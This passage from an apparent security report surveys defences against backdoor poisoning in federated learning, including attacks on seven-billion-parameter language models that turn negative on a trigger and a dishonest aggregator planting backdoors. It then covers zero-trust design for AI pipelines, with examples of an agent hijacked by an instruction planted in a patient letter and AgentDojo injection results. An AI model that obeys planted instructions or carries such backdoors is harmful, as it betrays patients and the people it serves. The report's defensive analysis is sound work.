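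| Rule | Accuracy, similar data | Accuracy, differing data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 71.2% | 47.0% | 76.7% |
| Median | 91.9% | 52.3% | 42.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 72.6% | 39.8% | 69.2% |
| Krum | 70.4% | 45.5% | 29.1% |
| Norm clipping | 82.6% | 61.8% | 75.6% |
| FLTrust | 95.4% | 88.3% | 18.8% |

When clients' data differed, the trimmed mean and Krum did worse than no defence, and the median's large advantage nearly disappeared. Norm clipping improved accuracy but hardly affected backdoors. These results are consistent with using clipping against attacks that reduce accuracy, but give reason not to rely on it for anything else. A tighter limit might have stopped more backdoors but made the model less accurate.

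FLTrust did best because the server has a small clean dataset of its own. The server trains on that data and gives less weight to client updates whose direction differs from that of its own update. A hospital consortium could perhaps assemble such a dataset from patients who consent. The dataset would have to be representative, or the server would give too little weight to updates from hospitals with unusual patients. However, FLTrust was among the eight defences that PoisonedFL overcame.

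In another retest, *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found attacks weaker than their inventors had reported. They simulated 100 clients, between 1% and 10% of them malicious, and selected ten at random in each round. In many earlier papers, the attacker took part in every round. They calculate that an attacker would need to control at least 71 of the 100 clients to be 99% sure of having four among the ten selected. They also gave the clients different data, computing power and connections, and judged each attack by its average result over the last tenth of the rounds.

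Under these conditions, attacks became unstable and depended heavily on the dataset. Several stopped working or visibly damaged the model's ordinary accuracy. However, Chen and colleagues did not let attackers scale up their updates, because they found that scaling harms accuracy and exposes the attacker. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found no such harm. The stage of training may explain the difference, since model replacement works best on a nearly finished model. By ruling out scaling, Chen and colleagues excluded one of the most effective attacks on a server that uses plain averaging.

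Most servers apparently aggregate updates without robust rules such as Krum. Of the 14 federated learning platforms that Chen and colleagues compared, only IBM FL, Alibaba's FederatedScope and Flower offered such rules.

In vertical federated learning, participants hold different information about the same people, as a hospital and an insurer might. Backdoor attacks in this setting also did worse than earlier studies had reported. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) ran published attacks through the same test on photographs. Earlier studies often reported success rates above 80%, but three of the attacks stayed below 30% in this test. Attacks succeeded mainly when the class the attacker wanted the model to predict was already the most common one.

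### Language models

Existing defences seem to transfer poorly to language models. In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had ten clients, up to four of them malicious, fine-tune three models with about seven billion parameters. One backdoor made the model write negatively about a subject when a trigger appeared. In LLaMA2-7B-Chat, five versions of this attack succeeded in 44% to 92% of tests with plain averaging. With FLAME, a defence that groups updates by direction, clips them and adds noise, the range was 49% to 88%. With FreqFed, which analyses the updates' frequencies, it was 53% to 94%.

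The researchers' own defence reduced all five rates to zero. It relies on malicious clients sending similar updates because they share a goal, while honest clients with different data send varied ones. The server draws a graph that links clients with similar updates, describes each client by its position in the graph, and drops those that differ from the majority.

According to the abstract, FedGraph consistently keeps attack success rates below 10%, but the paper's results include rates of 15%, 18% and 21%. In tests where the attacker wanted film reviews misclassified, the rates were 29% to 50%. These were about the same with and without the trigger, so the backdoor may have been gone even in those tests. More seriously, the defence may not hold against attackers who know about it and make their updates less alike. *XFED* (2026) already presents an attack on classifiers in which the malicious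 clients do not coordinate.

*FedLNS* (2026) tested simpler rules on a small language model and measured how much perplexity rose when the share of malicious clients went from zero to 40%. It rose by 28% with plain averaging, 18% with the median, 17% with Multi-Krum, 36% with the trimmed mean and 48% with norm clipping, so the last two did worse than plain averaging. The paper's own method limited the rise to 3%. But the model's perplexity was about 1,250 even without an attack, whereas a competent language model usually scores in the tens or lower. The model had barely learned to predict text, so these results are weak evidence of how the methods would perform on a useful one.

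### Hidden updates and the need to inspect them

Every rule above except plain averaging needs the individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. In the example with ten clients, the server would receive only the total of −10, so it couldn't take a median, clip the −19 or find out who had sent it. Without secure aggregation, the server can run any of the defences, but it can also try to reconstruct patients' records. With Krum, every client also receives a new model that contains one participant's unmasked update.

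A zero-knowledge range proof partly solves this problem. The client publishes a commitment, a value that fixes its update without revealing it, and proves that every number in the update lies between two limits. The server also checks that the masked update is the one the client committed to. With limits of −1 and 1, the server would reject both the −19 and the 10.40. A similar proof can limit the length of the whole update, which amounts to norm clipping on numbers the server never sees.

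The extra work grows with the size of the model, because the proof has to cover every weight. *EIFFeL* (2022), by Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, has the clients jointly check proofs about one another's hidden updates and leave out any update that fails. With 100 clients, ten of them malicious, a round of training a digit classifier took 2.4 seconds. That is quite practical for a model that small, but even the small set of additional weights that each client trained for LLaMA2 in the FedGraph experiments contains 16.8 million numbers.

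Even a perfect range proof protects a model only as well as the rule it enforces. The attack in A Little Is Enough sends values well inside any limit that honest clients could meet, and clipping did almost nothing against backdoors in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

A compromise that needs less computation is to divide 100 clients into ten random groups, use secure aggregation within each group and take the median of the ten totals. One attacker can then spoil only one group. But each client's update is hidden among only nine others, which gives the server a better chance of reconstructing records. Five attackers in different groups would also control half of the totals. The server could also run the inspection inside attested hardware, so that its operator never sees the updates. This avoids the mathematics but requires every client to trust the chip.

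### Federated learning on a blockchain

All the designs so far rely on one server to combine the updates correctly. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) describes how a dishonest server can plant a backdoor in a question-answering language model without access to any client's data. The attack barely changed the quality of the model's ordinary answers. A server can also exclude particular clients, or stop working.

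A blockchain can replace the central server. *Blockchained On-Device Federated Learning* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes an early design in which clients send their updates to several computers that maintain a ledger. These computers exchange and check the updates, then put them in a block. Each client downloads the block and computes the new model itself. No single operator can change the result, and a client can later prove that another client sent a particular update.

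Storing updates on a public ledger would be absurdly expensive. At two bytes per number, the 16.8 million numbers from one LLaMA2 client take up about 34 megabytes. On Ethereum, at the current 20,000 gas for each 32 bytes:

1,048,576 × 20,000 ≈ 2.1 × 10¹⁰ gas ≈ 350 full blocks ≈ 70 minutes

That is one update from one client. With ten clients and 20 rounds, as in the FedGraph experiments, the updates would use all of Ethereum's capacity for almost ten days, and each would cost roughly $420,000 at the prices Oda assumed. A practical system would therefore put only the updates' hashes on the ledger, and the members would download the updates from elsewhere to check the result. They would also need to agree on the order of additions and the rounding, because otherwise honest members could compute slightly different models and reject each other's work.

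Privacy is also harder to protect when several members recompute the average from individual updates, because all of them can try to reconstruct the records, where previously only one server could. Secure aggregation would prevent this, but it would also stop the members from inspecting the updates, just as it would stop a single server.

Agreement among the members confirms that they all received the same updates and applied the same rule. In the example with ten clients, every honest member would compute −1, sign it and add it to the ledger, and the model would still be poisoned even though the record was correct. Kim and colleagues' design checks whether a client's computing time fits the number of examples it claims to have used. This might expose a client that trained on fewer examples than it claimed, but not one that spent the time training a backdoor.

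Some designs go further and let members vote on each update after testing it on their own data. This can catch updates that make the model noticeably worse, but it would not catch Bagdasaryan and colleagues' striped-car backdoor, because a backdoored model scores well on ordinary tests and the voters don't know which cars to test. Voting also brings back the problem of fake clients if anyone can join. On a permissioned ledger, the members first have to decide whom to admit, and a hospital consortium that can do that reliably may need only one server and an outside auditor.

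## Zero-trust architecture for AI pipelines

After a consortium decides which hospitals to admit, it must still decide what each hospital, and each program it runs, may do once connected. In a conventional network, a firewall blocks outsiders, but anyone who gets past it can often reach many machines. This helps attackers who get in through a trusted package or with a stolen key. Zero trust applies the same checks to connections from inside the network as to those from outside.

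*Zero Trust Architecture* (NIST SP 800-207; Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) is the standard description of zero trust, and it tells designers to assume that an attacker is already on the network. In 2004 the Jericho Forum was already arguing against relying on a single barrier around a large network, and John Kindervag of the research firm Forrester later coined the term "zero trust".

### From request to decision

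Suppose a training job requests a folder of discharge letters. A policy enforcement point, here a gateway in front of the storage, holds the request and forwards it to the policy decision point, which consists of a policy engine and a policy administrator. The policy engine checks who or what sent the request, whether the machine has its security updates and runs only approved software, and whether the time, place and pattern of the request are normal. It then approves or refuses the request and logs the result. The policy administrator carries out the decision. If the request is approved, the administrator creates a credential for that session and signals the gateway to open a connection. If the engine later withdraws its approval, the administrator signals the gateway to close the connection.

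Rose and colleagues explain the aim of zero trust by comparing a network to an airport. Once passengers have cleared security, they can walk anywhere in the departure area, and staff trust them all equally. Similarly, if a hospital has only one checkpoint at the edge of its network, an intruder who gets past it can move throughout the network. If the hospital instead puts a checkpoint in front of each dataset and model, an intruder who gets through one reaches only what is behind it.

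Approval for one resource does not carry over to another, and it should cover only what the task needs, such as read access without write access. The engine may use network location as a factor, but location alone is never enough to grant access.

Rose and colleagues define zero trust in terms of decisions on each request, but their principles also let a system grant access for a session and rely on an identity check made "sometime recently". Zero trust therefore does not necessarily mean a fresh check on every request. That matters little for a doctor opening one file, but an AI agent may make hundreds of calls in a session and read a malicious document halfway through, so the hospital should check each of the agent's calls.

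### Identities for programs and agents

Most requests in an AI pipeline come from programs, which can't confirm a login on a phone. Engineers often give them a permanent key instead, which several programs may share. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) cites more than 80 machine identities for every human one in large organisations, and elsewhere up to 144. The gap suggests that the ratio depends heavily on what one counts. Even at the lower figure, there are too many identities to manage by hand.

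One recommended standard, SPIFFE, gives each program its own identity. In SPIRE, the main software for it, a service on each machine checks which program is running and issues it a certificate that lasts an hour by default. The program therefore doesn't need a permanent secret in its settings, where an attacker could steal it. Separate identities also mean that a hospital's logs, for example, show which job read which records, and that engineers can cut off one job without disturbing the others.

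An identity only shows who is making a request, so Kurtz and Krawiecka combine it with just-in-time access, in which an agent receives a permission when a task starts and loses it when the task ends.

Delegation makes this harder. An agent may pass part of its task and its credentials to another agent, and Kurtz and Krawiecka write that systems rarely verify such handovers cryptographically. They favour a signed record of each one. They also note that a series of permitted steps can have a result nobody approved. For example, a hospital might reasonably let an agent read a patient's file and send email, without intending it to email the file.

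The paper proposes a scheme but does not test it. Official standards for agents are also at an early stage, since NIST began its agent identity project only in 2026.

### Rules for each stage

During data collection, the hospital can divide the work among three identities. The crawler can add files to a holding area but not to the training set. A cleaning job reads the holding area and writes a new, dated version of the dataset. The training job can only read that version. An attacker who takes over the training job can copy the letters but can't alter them for the next run.

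Similar rules protect checkpoints during model development. A training job needs permission to save new checkpoints, but not to replace old ones or write to the evaluation records. An intruder who takes over the job could still save a backdoored checkpoint, but couldn't invent passing test scores for it. An insider who can change both is much more dangerous, so these permissions should belong to different people as well as different programs.

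Projects that use third-party packages should separate their build and release environments, so that programs that install or scan outside code do not run where the publishing credentials are. LiteLLM was exposed because it ran such a program alongside those credentials.

Training and serving machines need to contact very few outside addresses, so the hospital can block the rest. One mirror service could download approved models and packages and check their hashes, and the other machines would fetch everything from the mirror. They would then have no direct connection to Hugging Face, where the agent-built credential stealer sent stolen passwords.

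If a machine has to send data out, limiting its transfer speed can help protect large files. At ten megabits a second, copying Saint-Luc's model would take more than four days. But no practical limit would prevent the theft of a list of passwords, which is only a few kilobytes.

For agents, the enforcement point is a gateway between the model and its tools. When a doctor asks for a summary of one patient's file, the gateway can restrict the agent to reading only that file, for ten minutes. If an instruction planted in a letter in the file leads the agent to request another patient's records, the gateway blocks the request. The gateway can also hold calls with serious effects, such as sending a message outside the hospital, until a person approves them.

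People who have to approve too many calls will stop reading them. Rose and colleagues cite research on "security fatigue", where constant security demands wear users down. Fixed limits can reduce the number of approval requests. Anthropic (2025) reports in *Beyond permission prompts* that confining its programming agent to certain folders and network addresses cut permission requests by 84% in internal use. This is the company's own figure, and it doesn't measure the effect on attacks.

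### One malicious package and five keys

Suppose a developer's build job downloads packages, tests the software and publishes it. Its settings contain keys to five systems: the code repository, the dataset store, the model store, the cloud account and the package registry. If one of the downloaded packages is malicious, it runs with the job's permissions and can copy all five keys. The keys don't expire, so if it takes three days to replace them, the attacker has access to all five systems for three days.

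Now suppose the job has no permanent keys. The build platform signs a statement identifying the job's project and workflow. In exchange for this statement, the registry issues a token that allows publishing for 15 minutes, as PyPI does with Trusted Publishers. The malicious package can steal only that token, so the attacker gets access to one system for 15 minutes, or a quarter of a system-hour.

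However, each run of the job produces another token. If the package stays in the build for the same three days and the job runs 20 times a day, the attacker can collect 60 tokens, for a total of 15 system-hours.

| | Five permanent keys | 15-minute token |
|---|---|---|
| Systems exposed | 5 | 1 |
| Access from one run | 360 system-hours | 0.25 system-hours |
| Access from 60 runs in three days | 360 system-hours | 15 system-hours |
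| Attacker can publish a malicious release | Yes | Yes |

The short-lived token protects four systems completely and makes the clean-up much easier. It does little to protect the people who install the software, because publishing takes seconds. The two malicious LiteLLM versions of March 2026 appeared 13 minutes apart, so a single short-lived token could have been used to publish both.

The developer can also publish from a separate job that installs no outside packages. The build job then has no token to steal, but a malicious package can still alter the software during the build, and the release job will publish the altered version. Having a person approve each release helps only if they can compare it with something, such as a copy built independently on another machine.

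### Model keys for verified software

Access rules protect a model file in storage, but someone who controls the server can read the weights from its memory while the model runs. Attested hardware can prevent this by releasing the key to an encrypted model only to software that the owner has approved:

1. The owner encrypts the weights and gives the key to a key service.
2. The server starts in a protected mode. Its main processor hashes the system software and the serving program, then signs the hashes together with a random number from the key service, so that nobody can reuse an old statement.
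3. The graphics processor signs a similar statement about its own state.
4. The key service checks the signatures against the manufacturers' certificates and the hashes against its list of approved software.
5. If everything matches, the service sends the key in a form that only the protected program can open, and the program decrypts the weights in protected memory.

The key service acts as a policy decision point, releasing the key mainly on the basis of the machine's state. A thief who copies the storage gets only encrypted weights, and a server with altered software never receives the key. For a hospital using a public base model, the main benefit would be protecting the fine-tuned weights. A hospital that rents cloud servers has more to gain than one that runs its own, because the system also protects the weights from the cloud company's staff.

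Every update to the serving software changes its hash, so someone has to approve the new version before the server can load the model again. Approved software can still have flaws, and an attacker who exploited the llama.cpp flaw on such a server would run code inside the protected area, where the weights are already decrypted.

The slowdown from protected computing depends on how much data moves between chips. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), Zhu, Yin and colleagues measured language models answering questions on NVIDIA's H100 graphics processor. The slowdown was below 7% for most typical questions and close to zero for large models and long texts. The graphics processor computes at almost full speed in protected mode, and most of the delay comes from encrypting its traffic with the main processor. Some of the researchers work for Phala, a company that sells protected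 computing.

These figures apply to answering questions, which is usually the hospital's main use. Protection has slowed training on several H100s far more, as in the eightfold slowdown with four processors. NVIDIA claims that its next generation, Blackwell, runs at nearly the same speed with and without protection, but a manufacturer's claim is weaker evidence than an independent measurement.

Protection against the server's owner is also weaker than the design suggests. TEE.fail used stolen signing keys to undermine NVIDIA's protection as well, so that AI programs could run unprotected while appearing protected. The attack required physical access to a server, which most remote attackers lack but a cloud company's staff may have.

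### Laboratory builds, surveys and audits

*Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (Borchert, Howell and colleagues, 2025), NIST's practical guide SP 1800-35, describes 19 zero-trust systems that NIST built in a laboratory with 24 technology companies. The team defined eight groups of tests. In some, a thief used a stolen credential on a company or private laptop. In others, one service called another, or temporary permissions were withdrawn when a task ended. The team also used a program that imitates attackers to check whether the defences responded.

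These tests can show that the products enforce the rules their owners set, but not that organisations using them suffer fewer or smaller break-ins. The guide's summary nonetheless credits zero trust with "effectiveness against both internal and external threats". The companies that took part also sell the products. The guide covers conventional office computing, not AI pipelines.

Two of the first systems in the guide checked the user and the user's laptop but not the server holding the data. In an AI pipeline, that would leave the model server unchecked. Larger systems often had several decision points that did not share information, so one might have data showing that a laptop was missing updates and another that its user was behaving strangely. Borchert and colleagues also found it hard to understand the rules as a whole when they were spread over several products.

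Adoption surveys are even weaker evidence of security. A US executive order gave federal agencies until the end of the 2024 fiscal year to reach certain zero-trust goals. In a survey of 300 officials by the contractor GDIT (WashingtonExec, 2022), 63% expected their agencies to be on time or early, and 92% were confident in their agencies' defences. Officials can easily report confidence even if their defences are weak, and GDIT, as a contractor, has an interest in the subject.

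Government audits have been less favourable. In March 2025 the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of NASA's Zero Trust Architecture* (2025) found progress on the agency's corporate systems but delays on its mission systems and those of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that four Defense Department computing programmes had no plans for meeting the department's 2027 deadline. According to Federal News Network, an earlier audit found that the IRS, the US tax agency, had a detailed plan that still needed the right people and money. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration issued a further audit, *The IRS Has Made Limited Progress Implementing Zero Trust Data Principles* (2026), almost 18 months after the 2024 deadline.

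The auditors are independent, so their findings are more credible than the survey's. But the auditors measured how far agencies had carried out their plans, and an agency could complete every planned step and still suffer a serious break-in.

### Outcomes and incidents

None of this compares break-ins at similar organisations with and without zero trust. Rose and colleagues wrote in 2020 that measures for comparing its success with that of older strategies still had to be developed, and neither the guide nor the audits provide them.

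IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2021* found that organisations with mature zero trust lost an average of $3.28 million per breach, compared with $5.04 million for those without it. However, organisations that can afford mature zero trust probably have better security in other ways too. The report also covers only organisations that had a breach, so it can't show whether zero trust prevents breaches. IBM also sells zero-trust products.

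Incident reports give more specific evidence because they can show which control stopped an intruder. In 2022, three employees of the internet company Cloudflare entered their passwords on a fake login page. The attackers could not log in with the passwords alone, because Cloudflare also required a physical security key, which works only with the genuine site. A very similar attack at about the same time succeeded against the communications company Twilio. This is good evidence for security keys, but an organisation can use them without adopting the rest of zero trust.

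Cloudflare did less well in November 2023, when intruders reached its internal wiki, its bug database and some of its source code. According to its *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* (2024), they used one token and three machine credentials that Cloudflare had failed to replace after they were stolen in a break-in at Okta, a supplier of login services. The company credits its access rules, firewalls and security keys with keeping the intruders out of its main network. So the design seems to have limited the damage, while permanent machine credentials let the intruders in. Cloudflare then replaced more than 5,000 credentials.

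In August 2025, attackers stole tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat agent supplied by Salesloft, and used them to copy data from customers' accounts at Salesforce, which stores sales and support records. Google's security researchers estimated that the theft could have affected more than 700 organisations. Okta reported that an attempt on its account failed because the account accepted connections only from approved network addresses.

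The token was valid, but Okta also required the right address, which fits zero trust's use of context even though this control may look like the old reliance on network location. Cloudflare was among the victims, although it sells zero-trust products. An organisation's rules also have to cover the data it keeps with suppliers.

All these accounts come from companies that sell security products and had reason to stress what worked. Still, they are consistent with the Hugging Face intrusion, where the attackers gained the most access through one shared credential with administrator rights. A credential with fewer rights would probably have slowed them, although agents that could try thousands of paths might have found another one.

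*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang et al., 2024) ran a controlled test of a defence for AI agents in which the model chooses the tools it needs before it reads any outside text, then loses access to the others. With GPT-4o, this cut the attack success rate from about 58% to about 7%. In 17% of the test cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough for the attack, so removing the others could not help. The attacks were not designed to beat this defence, and attackers who adapt usually do better. The test supports limiting agents' permissions, but it does not cover machine identities, separate build environments or the rest of a pipeline.

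### Authorised sources and authorised agents

Zero trust controls who can add data but does not check whether the data is true. If a laboratory's account sends poisoned results from a healthy machine at a normal hour, the policy engine will approve the transfer. Narrow permissions reduce the number of hospital staff and paid annotators who can poison a dataset, and logs help to trace the poison later. Neither helps with comments on public web pages, whose writers need no permission from the hospital. Rose and colleagues accept that an organisation can't impose its internal rules on outsiders.

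The same problem arises when an authorised agent follows a hostile instruction. In 2020, before such agents were common, Rose and colleagues warned that an attacker might trick a security program into using its higher permissions on the attacker's behalf. A gateway can refuse calls the agent has no right to make, but it can't detect whether a hostile instruction prompted a permitted one. Like CaMeL, it also doesn't check whether the agent's summaries are true.

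Supporters often answer that the policy engine can recognise unusual behaviour, and Rose and colleagues expect it to detect a stolen account sooner than an ordinary network would. That seems likely for a receptionist's account that suddenly opens thousands of files. But a training job opens thousands of files every time it runs, so theft through it would be much harder to notice. The hospital would do better to block the job's outgoing connections.

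### The policy service as a target

An attacker who takes over the policy service can approve their own requests. Even read access helps an attacker, because the rules show which accounts can reach the most valuable data. Rose and colleagues recommend strict limits on who can change the rules, with a log of every change for auditors to check.

The service can also fail without an attack. If it becomes unreachable, users can't open anything it protects, which in a hospital could include the records of a patient in intensive care. Running copies in several places reduces the risk. A hospital would probably also want an emergency account that bypasses the service, but this is the kind of permanent privilege that zero trust is meant to remove, so every use of the account would need to trigger an alarm.

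Zero trust also adds to the supply chain because it needs identity services, gateways and monitoring programs, often with high privileges on many machines. Kurtz and Krawiecka cite the CrowdStrike outage of 2024 as a failure to govern machine identities. That seems a stretch, since the cause was a faulty update to security software, not a misused identity. The outage is better evidence of the damage a privileged security program can do when it malfunctions. The attack on Trivy, a security scanner, showed that a hostile update poses the same danger.

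### The labour of fine-grained rules

A pipeline with 30 programs and a total of 20 datasets, models and services has 600 possible pairings of a program with a resource. If a program could read, write or delete each resource, there are 1,800 possible permissions. The system should refuse most of them by default, but somebody has to find out which ones the programs need and update the rules whenever a program changes. If the rules are too tight, work stops, and engineers in a hurry tend to grant broad access and forget to withdraw it.

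Many organisations lack a complete list of what they own, which Borchert and colleagues name as one of the main obstacles to adopting zero trust. In a GDIT survey reported by Security Magazine, 48% of officials thought their agencies lacked enough technical expertise, and 58% named replacing or rebuilding old systems as a main challenge.

Borchert and colleagues reply that zero trust is a set of principles that organisations of any size can adopt gradually, using many products they already own. In their laboratory, they used discovery tools to record which machines communicated with each other, then drafted the first rules from the results. This saves a great deal of work, but if an intruder is already on the network, the draft rules could allow the intruder's traffic, so someone still has to review them.

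A gradual move to zero trust also leaves gaps, and Rose and colleagues expect attackers to look for the parts of an organisation that have not yet changed. A hospital with two engineers to spare could therefore begin with the few credentials that can publish software, replace the model or read patient records in bulk.
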